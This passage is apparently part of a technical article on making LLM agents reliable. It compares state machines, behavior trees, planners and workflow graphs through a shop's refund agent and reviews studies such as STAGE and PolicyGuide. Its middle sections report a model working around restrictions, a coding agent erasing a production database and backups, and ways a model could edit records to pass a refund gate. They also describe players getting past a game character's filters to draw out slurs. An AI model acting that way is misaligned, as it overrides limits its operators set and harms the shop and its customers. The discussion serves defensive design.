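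For the refund agent, Embabel's defaults come closest to the worked example, while Koog would need the extra fact and LangChain4j an extra test. This comparison covers only the designs. The documentation for the three frameworks has explanations and worked examples but no controlled evaluations, and InfoQ's August 2026 report on Embabel contains no measurements. The documentation's examples show that the planners can put steps in a valid order, but not that a planner produces better work than a fixed list or a prompt describing the same steps. The article and horoscope agents are also poor tests of planning, because a developer could easily have ordered their steps by hand.

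Embabel's *Choosing a Planner* describes GOAP as "deterministic but rigid" and offers an alternative in which a model picks each action. It advises against that alternative when a run must be reproducible or step order matters. Even with GOAP, only the planning is deterministic. The same world state always gives the same plan, but a model may produce a different result on each run, and the next plan depends on that result.

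### The model picks the goal and a planner finds the steps

A model can also choose what to aim for and leave the steps to a planner. Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, built characters of this kind for a firefighter training simulation. A car is on fire with a person inside, and there is an extinguisher nearby and a safe zone. Each character repeats this cycle:

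1. Ordinary code compares a few general goals, such as putting out fires, with the current situation. It lists the specific goals that are possible, such as "Put out Fire1".
2. If the character has perceived something new, the program prompts Mistral, a small open-weight model, to pick a goal from the list. The prompt describes the character's role and everything it has perceived.
3. If the goal or the situation has changed, an established planner called Fast Downward finds the actions. To put out the fire, the character walks to the extinguisher, picks it up, walks back and uses it.
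4. The character carries out the next action in the plan.

Mistral took about half a second to answer on a mid-range graphics card, and the planning was practically instant. Planning time matters more in a game. Orkin's *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* describes it as the method's drawback, because several characters have to plan while the same processor also handles physics and graphics.

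Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir tested nine scenarios with one, two or four characters and found the behavior plausible and coherent. A firefighter whose description prioritized saving people always saved them first. Another, whose description prioritized fires, usually fought the fire but occasionally rescued the person instead. A paramedic and a bystander also prioritized the rescue, although their descriptions suggested they would not. The bystander stayed out of danger only when the description stated in detail that the character would leave risky work to anyone better qualified.

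Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir base these findings on observation and give no success rates. They did not compare their characters with a behavior tree or with a model that made its own plans. They propose trying larger models, which may follow their assigned priorities more closely.

Combining goal-oriented action planning with a language model is meant to let characters cope with situations that no developer foresaw. It can handle new arrangements of people, fires and extinguishers. But people wrote the general goals and the actions by hand, so a character with no goal of warning passers-by will never decide to warn them.

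The division of labor limits the harm a bad choice can do. If a model choosing between the goals "refund paid" and "customer has an explanation" wrongly picks the refund, the planner still has to find a plan that goes through the eligibility check or the supervisor. A wrong choice matters more in the fire simulation, because every goal is achievable and the character will pursue whichever one the model picks.

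Embabel has a similar option called open mode, in which a model selects a goal from the user's request and the framework assembles the actions. By default, the program does not proceed if the model's confidence score is below 0.6. This helps only if the score reflects how likely the model is to be right. In Wake and Wagle's experiment with a small model, the scores ranked the options but were not reliable probabilities.

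### When a valid plan is the wrong plan

Orkin writes that GOAP guarantees valid plans, but the guarantee covers only what the designer declared, so a plan can satisfy every declaration and still be wrong.

#### Effects that don't happen

A planner assumes that each action will have its declared effects. In Koog's article agent, the review action prompts a model to review the draft, prints the feedback and sets "has review" to true. Publishing requires only that a review exists, so if the model found the article full of errors, the agent would still publish it unchanged. Koog's separation of belief from execution doesn't prevent this, because the execution function itself records only that a review took place. The developer could record the reviewer's verdict and require a favorable one, although the verdict would still be a model's opinion.

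Data types have the same limitation. Embabel can ensure that a horoscope exists before an action uses it, but not that the model extracted the right star sign. Embabel's *Appendix* describes a simulation that tests each plan before the program uses it. The simulation applies the declared effects, so it can't detect a false one.

An independent postcondition check, like the one in SharedKV-BT, can catch a missing effect after an action. The *create_goap_agent quickstart* for LangGOAP, a GOAP library for LangGraph, mentions validators that developers can attach to effects. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents Updating Action Descriptions and Plans* proposes handling repeated failures by having the agent log them, correct the action's description when it finds a pattern, and use a planner to repair existing plans. The agent must be able to tell whether an action achieved its postconditions, which is easy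 for a payment but hard for a written review.

#### Costs that are guesses

The costs in the refund example are invented, and a designer would have to weigh a supervisor's time against model fees and the customer's patience. Often only the ranking of the costs matters. For example, the planner would try the eligibility check before the supervisor whether the supervisor's cost was 2 or 200.

However, the planner does not account for the chance that the check will fail. Suppose a share *p* of orders are eligible and supervisors always approve the rest. Checking first costs 5 for an eligible order and 10 for any other, or 10 − 5*p* on average. Going straight to the supervisor costs 1 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 9. Checking first costs less on average only if more than a fifth of orders are eligible. A shop could include these odds in its costs, but it would need records of past cases to estimate the odds.

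Embabel limits each cost to between 0 and 1 and sets it to 0 by default. If the developer leaves the costs out, every plan has a total cost of 0, so the costs don't lead the planner to check eligibility before involving a supervisor.

Only a precondition can rule out an action, because the planner will still use a high-cost action if no other route remains. If the shop added a "goodwill refund" action for exceptional cases and gave it a cost of 50, the planner would avoid it while a lower-cost route existed, but would use it once the supervisor declined and no other route was left.

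#### Goals that are hard to write as facts

"Refund paid" is a poor goal, although it is easy to write as a fact. After a refusal, the planner searches for another way to reach the goal, so every ineligible customer goes to a supervisor, even one who would have accepted the refusal. The behavior tree did this too, but its designer had written the supervisor branch explicitly.

The shop might try the goal "request settled", which either a refund or an explanation can achieve. If `explain_refusal` has a cost of 1 and no preconditions, it becomes the lowest-cost plan, and the agent would refuse every refund without checking anything.

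The designer could then make a recorded refusal a precondition for explaining. No action would declare a refusal as its effect, so the planner would first plan for the refund, at a cost of 5. If the check resulted in a refusal, explaining would cost 1 and the supervisor route 7, so the agent would explain. To let customers object, the designer would need another fact, "dispute open", that blocks the explanation. The preconditions would then contain most of what the state machine's Explain state showed in two lines.

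Other goals cannot be handled this way at all. Embabel's horoscope agent is supposed to write something amusing, but its goal is met as soon as text of the right type exists.

#### Preconditions that someone forgot

Suppose customers can give an order number, and a developer removes the identity requirement from `fetch_order` to speed things up. Nothing else in the table requires an identity check. The planner now finds the plan `fetch_order`, `check_eligibility`, `issue_refund`, at a cost of 4 instead of 5, and the agent issues refunds without checking who the customers are.

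This would happen in every run, because the planner leaves out any step that no later step depends on. It can also leave out useful work for the same reason. Embabel's developers say that GOAP skips research that isn't on the optimal path, and they offer a different planner for agents that should gather information before they write. A state machine still runs an identity check that has no stated purpose, because the check is part of the sequence.

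A fact can also be too vague. "Refund authorised" doesn't specify an order, so the agent could get one order approved and refund another, as in the state machine. F.E.A.R. avoided such mix-ups by planning for one enemy at a time. In Embabel, an action normally receives the most recent object of the type it needs. If the agent fetched a laptop order after the headphones refund was approved, the payment action could receive the laptop order with the headphones approval. The approval should therefore contain the order number, and the payment action should check that it matches the order it receives.

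These requirements are safest when attached to the action that can do harm. If `issue_refund` itself requires a verified identity and an approval for the same order, removing a precondition from `fetch_order` does not let the planner skip those checks before issuing a refund.

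## What a fixed structure can and cannot guarantee

Attaching the identity check and the approval to `issue_refund` ensures that no refund comes before an authorisation, but not that the authorisation is correct. Suppose the shop accepts late returns of faulty goods, and a model judges from the chat whether the headphones are faulty. If the model wrongly decides that they are, the program still records an authorisation, every step happens in the right order, and the shop pays a refund it didn't owe.

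### Order and content

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns an agent's looping and branching to code, because they are correct only if they happen exactly as specified. It leaves the model work such as summarizing a text or judging a case, where nobody can specify the output in advance. In the paper's example, an agent fetches eight web pages, summarizes each and writes a report. A model that controls its own steps might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, while a three-line loop fetches all eight every time. The loop does not affect whether the summaries are accurate.

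Some arithmetic shows how much this can help. Suppose a task has ten steps. At each step, the model has a 2% chance of a routing error (going to the wrong next step) and a 2% chance of a content error (doing the step's work badly). If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the run, the chance of success is:

- when the model chooses the steps: (0.98 × 0.98)¹⁰ = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%
- when code chooses the steps: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

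Removing every routing error therefore raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, but 18% of runs still fail. Over 50 steps, the success rate is 13% with routing errors and 36% without them. If the routing and content error rates are equal, the gain peaks at 25 points, at about 34 steps. In longer tasks, content errors alone cause most runs to fail.

The gain also depends on how often the model chooses the wrong next step. With a routing error rate of 0.1% instead of 2%, the model-directed agent would succeed 81% of the time, almost as often as the fixed one. The models in Huyut's simulated bank were closer to this case, since they rarely broke an explicit rule about order but did miscount days.

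Qi and colleagues argue that a stronger model can't fix unreliable control, because even small errors compound over a long run. That is true, but content errors compound in the same way, and putting the loop in code doesn't prevent them. A postcondition check like the one in SharedKV-BT can catch some of them if code can test the result.

Real errors are not independent either. A model that misunderstands the customer's first message will probably get several later steps wrong, so errors cluster in fewer runs than the calculation assumes. A content error can also make a fixed structure take the wrong branch, as when a customer disputes a refusal and the model labels the reply "accepts".

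The main reason for fixing the order, however, is that a rule such as "no refund before an authorisation" can then hold in every run, including the ones that fail. The 82% success rate is a probability and doesn't measure this. A shop may reasonably care more about the rule than about the success rate, and a designer can check that the rule holds before the agent serves any customers.

### Checking the order before the agent runs

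#### Reachability in a state machine

For a state machine, the check asks whether any path along the arrows leads from one state to another. The designer of the refund agent can test the authorisation rule in three steps:

1. Delete the two transitions that represent an authorisation, from Check rules to Pay and from Supervisor to Pay.
2. Start at Identify and mark every state that the remaining transitions can reach.
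3. If Pay has no mark, every path to a payment uses one of the deleted transitions.

Here the search marks Find order, Check rules, Explain, Supervisor and Close, but not Pay. If we delete the "verified" transition instead, the machine gets stuck in Identify, so the identity check is unavoidable too. The search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, so it remains fast for large machines.

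The search follows every arrow, including both labels the model can choose in Explain, so the result holds whatever the customer or the model writes. But it covers only what is in the table, which doesn't include order numbers.

#### Searching a behavior tree for a bad run

A behavior tree has no arrows showing the order of events, because that order depends on which leaves succeed. The offline test by Köckemann and colleagues, which looks for nodes that run before their data exists, can also check rules about order. The designer invents a piece of data called "authorisation". Check eligibility and Ask supervisor produce it when they succeed, and Issue refund requires it. A planner then searches for a way to reach a state where Issue refund is running without the authorisation. If no plan reaches that state, no run that the test can represent breaks the rule.

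The planner would find a plan on the refund tree because the condition "authorisation on record?" succeeds at once, and the refund begins without either of the two actions running. The plan is a false alarm if the record is genuine, but it shows a real fault if something else wrote the record. The designer can remove the alarm by declaring that the condition also supplies the authorisation, but the test then relies on the record being right.

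The method is fast because it tests one rule at a time and replaces every subtree unrelated to that rule with a single leaf that may succeed or fail. On randomly generated trees, almost every test took less than a second. On trees from the company's warehouse robots, it found only minor faults. Köckemann and colleagues had expected this because several hundred robots were already using those trees every day.

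Testing one rule at a time also limits what the rules can express. In addition, the planner's version of a sequence doesn't go back to a child once it has succeeded, so the designer would have to model the expiry of an identity check as a separate event to test what happens when it expires halfway through.

#### APSIS

Developers often build an agent's workflow with a framework such as LangGraph, which leaves the graph implicit in ordinary program code. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) describes APSIS, a tool that recovers the graph and looks for faults without running the agent. One example is a research workflow that cost $47,000 when it should have cost less than $50. Its "verify" step always returned to "analyze", so the run could never end. Each step was fine by itself, and the framework compiled the workflow without an error.

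APSIS works in three stages:

1. It translates the workflow into a common format, a graph of steps, connections and shared data. Labels record how each part behaves, for example which inputs a step must have and what happens when two steps write to the same place.
2. It compares the graph with twelve patterns, each of which describes a known type of fault. One pattern matches a loop with no way out.
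3. It reports each match, together with the step or connection responsible.

If the model can choose among several next steps, APSIS considers all of them. It treats a connection it can't determine in advance as unsafe.

Chen and colleagues collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as faults in a workflow's logic. Only about a quarter of these faults could be found by checking the arrangement of steps and connections. The rest depended on how a step behaved, as when two parallel steps wrote to the same field and one result overwrote the other.

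To measure accuracy, they ran APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and the corrected version of each.

| Method | Faulty workflows flagged | Corrected workflows flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |

Without the behavior labels, APSIS found only 50% of the faults. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 33 of them.

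These results make APSIS a useful test before release, but an 84% detection rate is not a guarantee. The true rate is probably lower, because the benchmark includes only faults that leave a trace in the graph, and Chen and colleagues developed the patterns from 31 reports in the same collection. The patterns describe faults that many workflows share. The refund rule is specific to one shop, so the shop's developer would have to add it as a new pattern, which the tool allows.

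### Keeping a guarantee around a learned controller

These checks treat a model's choice as unpredictable and ask whether any choice can break the rule. A result from robotics goes further, since it also guarantees that the task gets finished. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, start with a tree whose hand-designed controller provably works. They want to add a neural network that is more efficient but might do anything. Their construction is:

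```
Sequence
    Fallback
        Condition: safely away from danger?
        Action: emergency controller
    Fallback
        Condition: time left for the network?
        Action: hand-designed controller
    Action: neural network
```

On each tick, the tree first checks whether the system is too close to danger. If it is, the emergency controller takes over and moves it away. Otherwise, the tree checks a clock. The network has control until its time is up, and then the hand-designed controller completes the task.

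Sprague and Ögren prove that this tree never enters the dangerous region and always reaches the goal in finite time. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the network. It does need five conditions:

- **Bounded steps.** Neither the network nor the hand-designed controller can move the system more than a distance *d* in one tick.
- **A wide enough margin.** The zone in which the emergency controller takes over is wider than *d*, so no single step can jump across it. From anywhere in that zone, the emergency controller avoids the danger and returns the system to safety in finite time.
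- **A time limit.** The network loses control after a fixed time.
- **A fallback that works.** The hand-designed controller reaches the goal in finite time from wherever the emergency controller leaves the system, and it doesn't set off the emergency controller on the way.
- **The same goal.** The network and the hand-designed controller count the same situations as success.

The fourth condition can be hard to meet, because two controllers might push the system back and forth across a single boundary forever. A second version of the theorem therefore uses two boundaries. The emergency controller takes over at the outer boundary and keeps control until the system reaches the inner one, just as a thermostat switches on and off at different temperatures.

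In a simulation, the tree had to move a cart to swing a pole upright and balance it. The network alone took 10.3 seconds, almost exactly the theoretical optimum, and the hand-designed controller took 20.2. The combined tree took 14.8 seconds and used about 20% more effort than the network alone. The guarantee therefore reduced performance, but the tree was still much better than the hand-designed controller. The proof is a more important result than this test, which covers only one simulated task.

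#### Which conditions a language model can meet

Sprague and Ögren's theorem applies to systems that move through a continuous space, so for a language model leaf it serves as an analogy.

| Condition | Language model leaf in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Bounded steps | Fails if the model can call `issue_refund`, because one call goes straight from "not paid" to "paid". Holds if the leaf can only write text or make small, capped changes. |
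| A wide enough margin | Code can refuse a call in time, but no emergency controller can take back a payment. |
| A time limit | Easy to meet if the model call runs in the background and the program can cancel it. |
| A fallback that works | A standard form or a human can settle a refund request, although the human may take any length of time. |
| The same goal | Code can test "refund paid" but not "the customer got a good explanation". |

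The first condition has a counterpart in money. Suppose the model may grant goodwill credits of at most €10 each, and the shop wants to limit them to €50 a day. If the program stops credits once the day's total exceeds €40, the total can't pass €50, whatever the model does. Without the cap on each credit, checking the total between calls wouldn't enforce the limit, since the first credit could be €5,000.

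The tree on the cart checks only the system's current state, whereas a program can also read a proposed tool call before running it. For example, it can add the requested credit to the day's total and refuse the call if the sum is too high. This works when the call's arguments reveal its effect, as an amount of money does, but it works badly for a tool that runs arbitrary commands, because a short command can start a long script without showing what the script does.

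The fallback is the hardest condition to meet outside routine work. Sprague and Ögren already had a controller that could do the whole task, only more slowly. Nobody has written code by hand that can fix any bug, so a coding agent has nothing comparable to fall back on. Its developers can still block forbidden actions, but they can't guarantee that it will finish the task.

#### Learned controllers that undo each other's work

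A learned controller can stay out of danger and still undo what an earlier part of the tree achieved. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer theorem that covers all behavior trees. The designer numbers the leaves in the order the task should progress. The tree is certain to finish if each leaf's controller hands over control within a time limit and never sends the system back to an earlier leaf.

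Rietz and colleagues simulated a warehouse where a robot had to collect and deliver items while avoiding a forklift. Without constraints, the robot succeeded in 78% of episodes, but in 55% it lost hold of an item and had to pick it up again. The researchers then trained an estimator to predict which actions would undo progress, and blocked those actions. When they applied the block during training, success rose to 93% and the robot never lost an item. When they added it only after training, the robot almost never lost an item, but success fell to 44%. The controllers had learned to rely on moves they could no longer make, and many runs timed out.

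A second set of controllers, penalized during training for undoing progress, lost only one percentage point when the block was added afterwards. Constraints added after training therefore do most harm to a component that never had a reason to avoid the blocked actions. The same could happen when a shop puts new gates around a finished language model. The loss might be smaller, because a language model, unlike these controllers, can read the reason for a refusal and try something else. Even the best robot failed in 7% of episodes despite the theorem. It came too close to the forklift in 19% of episodes, so the theorem's conditions did not fully hold.

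### Every route must pass through the structure

A proof about a diagram applies to the real agent only if every route to the protected effect passes through the structure. Suppose the developers also gave the refund agent a tool that runs database commands, so that it could look up delivery dates. If a command can trigger a payment, the model can bypass the Pay state. The reachability search would still find no path that avoids authorisation, because the table doesn't include the database tool.

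Some of these routes are easy to overlook. Another agent in the same company may have its own access to payments. A tool that issues store credit or discount codes can cost the shop as much as a refund. The model might also be able to edit the records that the gate reads. If it can change the delivery date in an order record, it can make `check_eligibility` return "eligible", and the payment will go through the gate with a valid authorisation. The shop therefore has to protect those records as well as the action behind the gate.

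Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that erased a company's production database and its backups within seconds while trying to fix a configuration error. The agent had a credential with far more permissions than it needed, and no step required a human to confirm the deletion. One of the new faults APSIS found was milder but had the same form. The workflow included a reviewer but returned the final revision without having it reviewed.

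Models sometimes look for ways around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around one instead of stopping.

The gate is therefore safest at the last point that all routes share, which for refunds is the payment service. That service should accept a request only with a credential that the control program holds and that none of the model's tools can read or use. The designer can then check the condition by listing everything that has the credential, which is much easier than listing everything a model might try.

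### A fixed role with free speech

A structure can control a model's every action and still leave it free to say things the structure's designers never wanted. Epic Games found this out on 16 May 2025, when it added a talking Darth Vader to the shooter Fortnite. Fortnite's *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) describes Vader as a boss whom players could recruit to their team and then talk to. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a speech model from ElevenLabs powered the conversations. Epic had fixed Vader's role in the game, but a model generated his lines during play.

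PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern and that by 8:30 players were sharing a clip in which Vader swore. A streamer had cursed at him while asking what he ate, and he repeated the curse while telling her that such language was beneath her. About 40 minutes later, another player posted a video of him using a homophobic slur, apparently in response to a question about British slang for cigarettes. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had pushed a fix.

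An Epic representative told Game File, for *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, that the team had built instructions and filters to prevent responses that broke its rules. Players got past them within hours. The first clip shows why this is hard to prevent. Vader's reply broke the rules while scolding a player for bad language, which is in character for him.

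Epic also had a rule about Vader's actions. If a player kept trying to make him break his instructions, he would leave the team, and that player couldn't recruit him again in the same session. Such a rule limits how long the abuse can go on, but it takes effect only after the attempts have begun, and a player needed only one sentence for a clip.

The state machine stops the model from paying a refund, but not from telling a customer that the refund has been approved. A game studio can listen to every line of recorded dialogue before release, and the refund agent can use a similar approach for its most important statements. The program can send the approval message itself, as fixed text, once the payment service has confirmed the payment. A filter can also hold back any message from the model that mentions an approval, although it will sometimes miss one with unexpected wording.

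## Measured effects on reliability and cost

Developers have to measure how often a shop's agent settles requests correctly, even if they have proved that no refund can come before an authorisation. They need to run each task several times, because a model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

### pass^k

The average success rate, the share of all runs that succeed, does not show this inconsistency. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k runs, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its runs are independent, its pass^3 is 0.9³, or about 73%, and its pass^8 is about 43%.

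An agent with the same average can also have a higher pass^3. If it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, its average and its pass^3 are both 90%. When runs are independent, an agent that averages 90% can have a pass^3 anywhere from 73% to 90%, depending on whether its failures are spread over many tasks or clustered in a few. Clustered failures are easier to handle because the shop can identify the requests the agent gets wrong and send them to a human.

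For this reason, pass^k has to be computed task by task. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. A task with three successes in four runs has six possible pairs of runs, and both runs succeeded in three of them, so it contributes 50% to pass^2. Raising the overall average to the power k would be simpler, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this generally gives a different number. The difference can be large. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs and had a pass^8 of about 25%, while 0.61⁸ is only 2%.

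The better-known pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming tasks, where developers can use tests to find the attempt that worked. It doesn't suit tasks like issuing refunds, where a shop would have paid out every attempt before it could choose the best one. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 in a plain loop solved 99.1% of τ²-bench's telecom tasks at least once in three runs, but only 74.6% in all three.

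### STAGE

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, measured what a fixed workflow graph does to pass^3. They work at BMO Financial Group, a bank that is piloting the system internally. STAGE works as follows:

1. Before any case arrives, a language model helps split the written policy into small tasks. Each task becomes a node with the relevant part of the policy, a few tools and a required format for the result. People review the graph and then freeze it.
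2. During a run, a coded coordinator gives the model the current node and the facts recorded so far.
3. The model does the task and returns its findings and evidence in the required format.
4. The coordinator checks the format and has the model try again if it is wrong. Otherwise, it stores the new facts and follows the declared transition to the next node.

The baseline was a single agent that received the whole policy and managed its own steps. STAGE and the baseline used the same underlying model in each comparison and ran every case three times. Luo and colleagues tested four models on three public workflows and three of those models on two private banking workflows, for a total of 18 comparisons. STAGE had the higher pass^3 in all of them, by 7.5 to 66 percentage points.

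| Workflow | Size of the graph | Baseline pass^3 | STAGE pass^3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse | 6 steps in a row | 73.0–88.0% | 88.5–95.5% | 7.5–16.0 |
| Retail | 5 nodes, 1 decision | 27.5–60.0% | 65.0–72.5% | 10.0–45.0 |
| Telecom | 13 nodes, 2 decisions | 25.0–32.5% | 57.5–92.5% | 30.0–60.0 |
| Card disputes (private) | 26 nodes, 9 decisions | 24.0–54.0% | 70.0–96.0% | 42.0–66.0 |
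| Payslip fraud (private) | 25 nodes, 5 decisions | 17.6–27.5% | 62.7–82.4% | 35.3–64.7 |

The gains were smallest on the short, unbranched workflow, where the baseline already did well. On card disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna with STAGE had an average success rate and a pass^3 of 96.0%, so it must have solved 48 of the 50 cases in every run and failed the same two each time.

On the dispute cases with the longest procedures, the baseline reached an acceptable outcome in 72% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, but never carried out every required operation in a valid order. STAGE carried them all out in a valid order in 70% to 91% of runs. CXBench found the same gap between outcome and process. A graph is well suited to closing this gap because the required operations are nodes that the run must pass through.

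#### Shorter instructions and coded routing

Luo and colleagues also removed one feature at a time while keeping the graph fixed. In one version, every node contained the full policy instead of the relevant part. In the other, the model picked the next node itself. The table gives pass^3.

| Workflow and model | Baseline | Full policy in every node | Model picks the next node | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
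| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5% | 70.0% | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 72.5% |
| Card disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Card disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 90.0% |

Neither routing nor short instructions was enough alone. With Haiku on Telecom, removing either one eliminated the entire gain over the baseline. Routing mattered more on Telecom, while short instructions mattered more on card disputes, even though the dispute graph has more decisions. A developer who copies only the graph and still pastes the whole policy into every prompt may therefore see little improvement.

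The routing test was harsh because the model could jump to any node in the graph, including nodes not connected to the current one. SHERPA and several other systems let the model choose only among permitted transitions. That design might have lost much less, but Luo and colleagues did not test it.

#### How far the results reach

Luo and colleagues chose models that were cheap to run, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest ones. Outsiders cannot repeat the two banking tests, which produced the largest gains, because the policies and cases are private. The Telecom and Retail percentages all move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that each test had 40 tasks and that a single task could shift a score by that much.

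Nobody measured how long it took to build, review and maintain the graphs. An error in a frozen graph would make the affected cases fail in every run.

A language model simulated the telecom customers, and the choice of that model can greatly affect the results. *Think Before You Act* describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. The system raised telecom pass^3 by an average of 16.9 points across eight models when GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, but the gain disappeared when gpt-oss-120b did.

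Some of STAGE's gain may come from Claude Opus 4.8's analysis of the policy rather than from the coordinator. Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the four being tested, generated the graphs, and the baseline never had access to its analysis. StateFlow's rewritten prompt produced about half of the improvement in one case, but STAGE included no comparable test.

### Fixed and model-directed translation of COBOL

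STAGE changed the instructions, the number of model calls and the routing all at once. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, varied only what controlled execution. COBOL is an old programming language that many banks and governments still depend on. Lwin and Kumar had three models translate programs from a standard COBOL test suite into Python. The programs averaged about 1,200 lines, and each came with tests of its output.

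In the fixed version, code applied, validated and tested the model's translation, always in the same order and with a limited number of retries. In the other version, the model chose the tools, their order, how to repair errors and when to stop. Both versions used the same prompts, tools and programs.

Lwin and Kumar measured accuracy, the share of a program's tests on which the translation gives the right output. They also measured worst-case accuracy, which is the 5th percentile of accuracy over repeated runs of the same program, and the success rate, which is the share of runs in which the translation works without errors and passes every test.

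| Model | Control | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 96.6% | 95.9% | 90.2% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 96.9% | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| | Model | 96.4% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fixed | 96.1% | 95.1% | 87.2% |
| | Model | 95.8% | 94.1% | 90.6% |

Fixed control was more accurate with every model, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and by 0.3 to 1.0 points in the worst case. Lwin and Kumar give no significance tests, so differences this small may be due to chance. Model control had a higher success rate with every model, by a larger margin of 1.6 to 3.4 points.

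The paper concludes that fixed control makes results more consistent, but this is clear only for Grok, whose worst case was 1.0 point below its average under fixed control and 1.7 points below under its own control. For the other two models, the gap was almost the same either way.

Model control can have more successes but lower accuracy because its failed runs passed fewer tests. A successful run scores 100% on accuracy, so the figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max imply that its failed runs passed about 66% of tests under fixed control and 43% under model control. Fixed control therefore leaves less to repair if a programmer is going to fix the failed translations anyway, but model control did slightly better if only a perfect translation is useful.

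Lwin and Kumar also compared a final translation of each program. The fixed version passed 9,006 tests and the model-directed version 8,986, although the subtotals for the parts of the test suite don't add up to these figures. Both versions passed more tests than the original COBOL programs, which passed 8,886, so the count doesn't measure only how faithful a translation is. The two methods appear to have translated about equally well.

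The clear difference was in the amount of computation. For the more complex groups of programs, model control often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while fixed control used about 400,000 to 700,000. Fixed control reduced token use by a factor of up to 3.5. The paper also estimates costs. For one group of programs, each success cost about $40 with fixed control and more than $140 with model control. These estimates imply about $60 per million tokens, well above the models' list prices, so the ratio is more useful than the dollar figures.

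Since the tests show which translations failed, a developer could use fixed control first and retry only the failures under model control. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 9% of the programs would need a retry. At 3.5 times the tokens per program, the retries would add only about a third to total token use (0.09 × 3.5 ≈ 0.32). No one has measured how many of the failed programs the retries would translate correctly.

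### PolicyGuide

*PolicyGuide* tests a different arrangement, in which the agent keeps choosing its own actions and a second model advises it. GPT-5.4 first turns each company policy into a graph of 104 to 158 nodes, and people check the graph against the policy. Then, each time the customer writes:

1. The second model, called the verifier, lists the customer's open requests and looks up where each one stands in the graph.
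2. It walks forward from there, checking each node's condition against the conversation and the tool results.
3. It stops at the first unmet condition and tells the agent what to do next, such as asking for a customer number.
4. Code stores the new position for the next turn.

If the agent tries to change a record before the graph allows it, the program blocks the call and runs the verifier again.

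With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, average pass^4 across three customer service areas rose from 42% to 62%. The gain was largest on Telecom, partly because of the share of its policy's requirements that depend on sequence, according to the paper.

| Area | Requirements that depend on order | Plain agent, pass^4 | With PolicyGuide, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
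| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The retail gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Telecom support involves long chains of diagnosis, repair and rechecking, often on the customer's own phone, and an agent can easily lose track of which step it is on. The airline policy has almost no such chains, yet its gain was 16 points, so keeping steps in order cannot be the whole explanation.

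PolicyGuide's ablations help answer the question that STAGE left open. On 40 telecom tasks, the plain agent had a pass^4 of 25.0%. Putting the graph in the agent's own prompt raised this only to 32.5%, and on retail tasks it lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%. On the telecom tasks, the agent reached 35.0% with a verifier that had the policy text but no graph, and 67.5% with a verifier that had the graph. So, at least for this model, the graph was of little use unless something other than the acting agent tracked progress through it.

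PolicyGuide raised telecom pass^3 from 22.6% to 68.2% without taking over the routing. This gain of 45.6 points is within STAGE's range of 30 to 60, although the models and task sets differed, so STAGE's improvement may not depend on having code control the routing. In both systems, the acting model doesn't have to remember where it is in the procedure. Code tracks this in STAGE, while in PolicyGuide a model judges the progress and code only stores it.

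PolicyGuide, the weaker form of control, blocks a forbidden call once and then stops blocking such calls until the customer's next message, so that the agent can't get stuck. In tests that forced the agent to repeat a forbidden change immediately, PolicyGuide let it through every time. It would help the refund agent follow the right steps, but `issue_refund` would still need a coded gate that never switches off.

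The guided agent also broke the procedure quite often. In 160 telecom runs, it reached the correct outcome 142 times, but only 90 of those runs included every required step in order. The plain agent reached the correct outcome 79 times, and 28 of those runs included every step in order. τ²-bench bases pass^k only on the outcome, so the metric makes both agents look more compliant than they were.

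### Why structure sometimes saves money

In the COBOL study, fixed control cut token use by a factor of up to 3.5, but STAGE cost more than its baseline in 16 of 18 comparisons. It cost 5.3 to 14 times as much per case with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.77 to 1.34 times as much with Gemma 4, a small open model.

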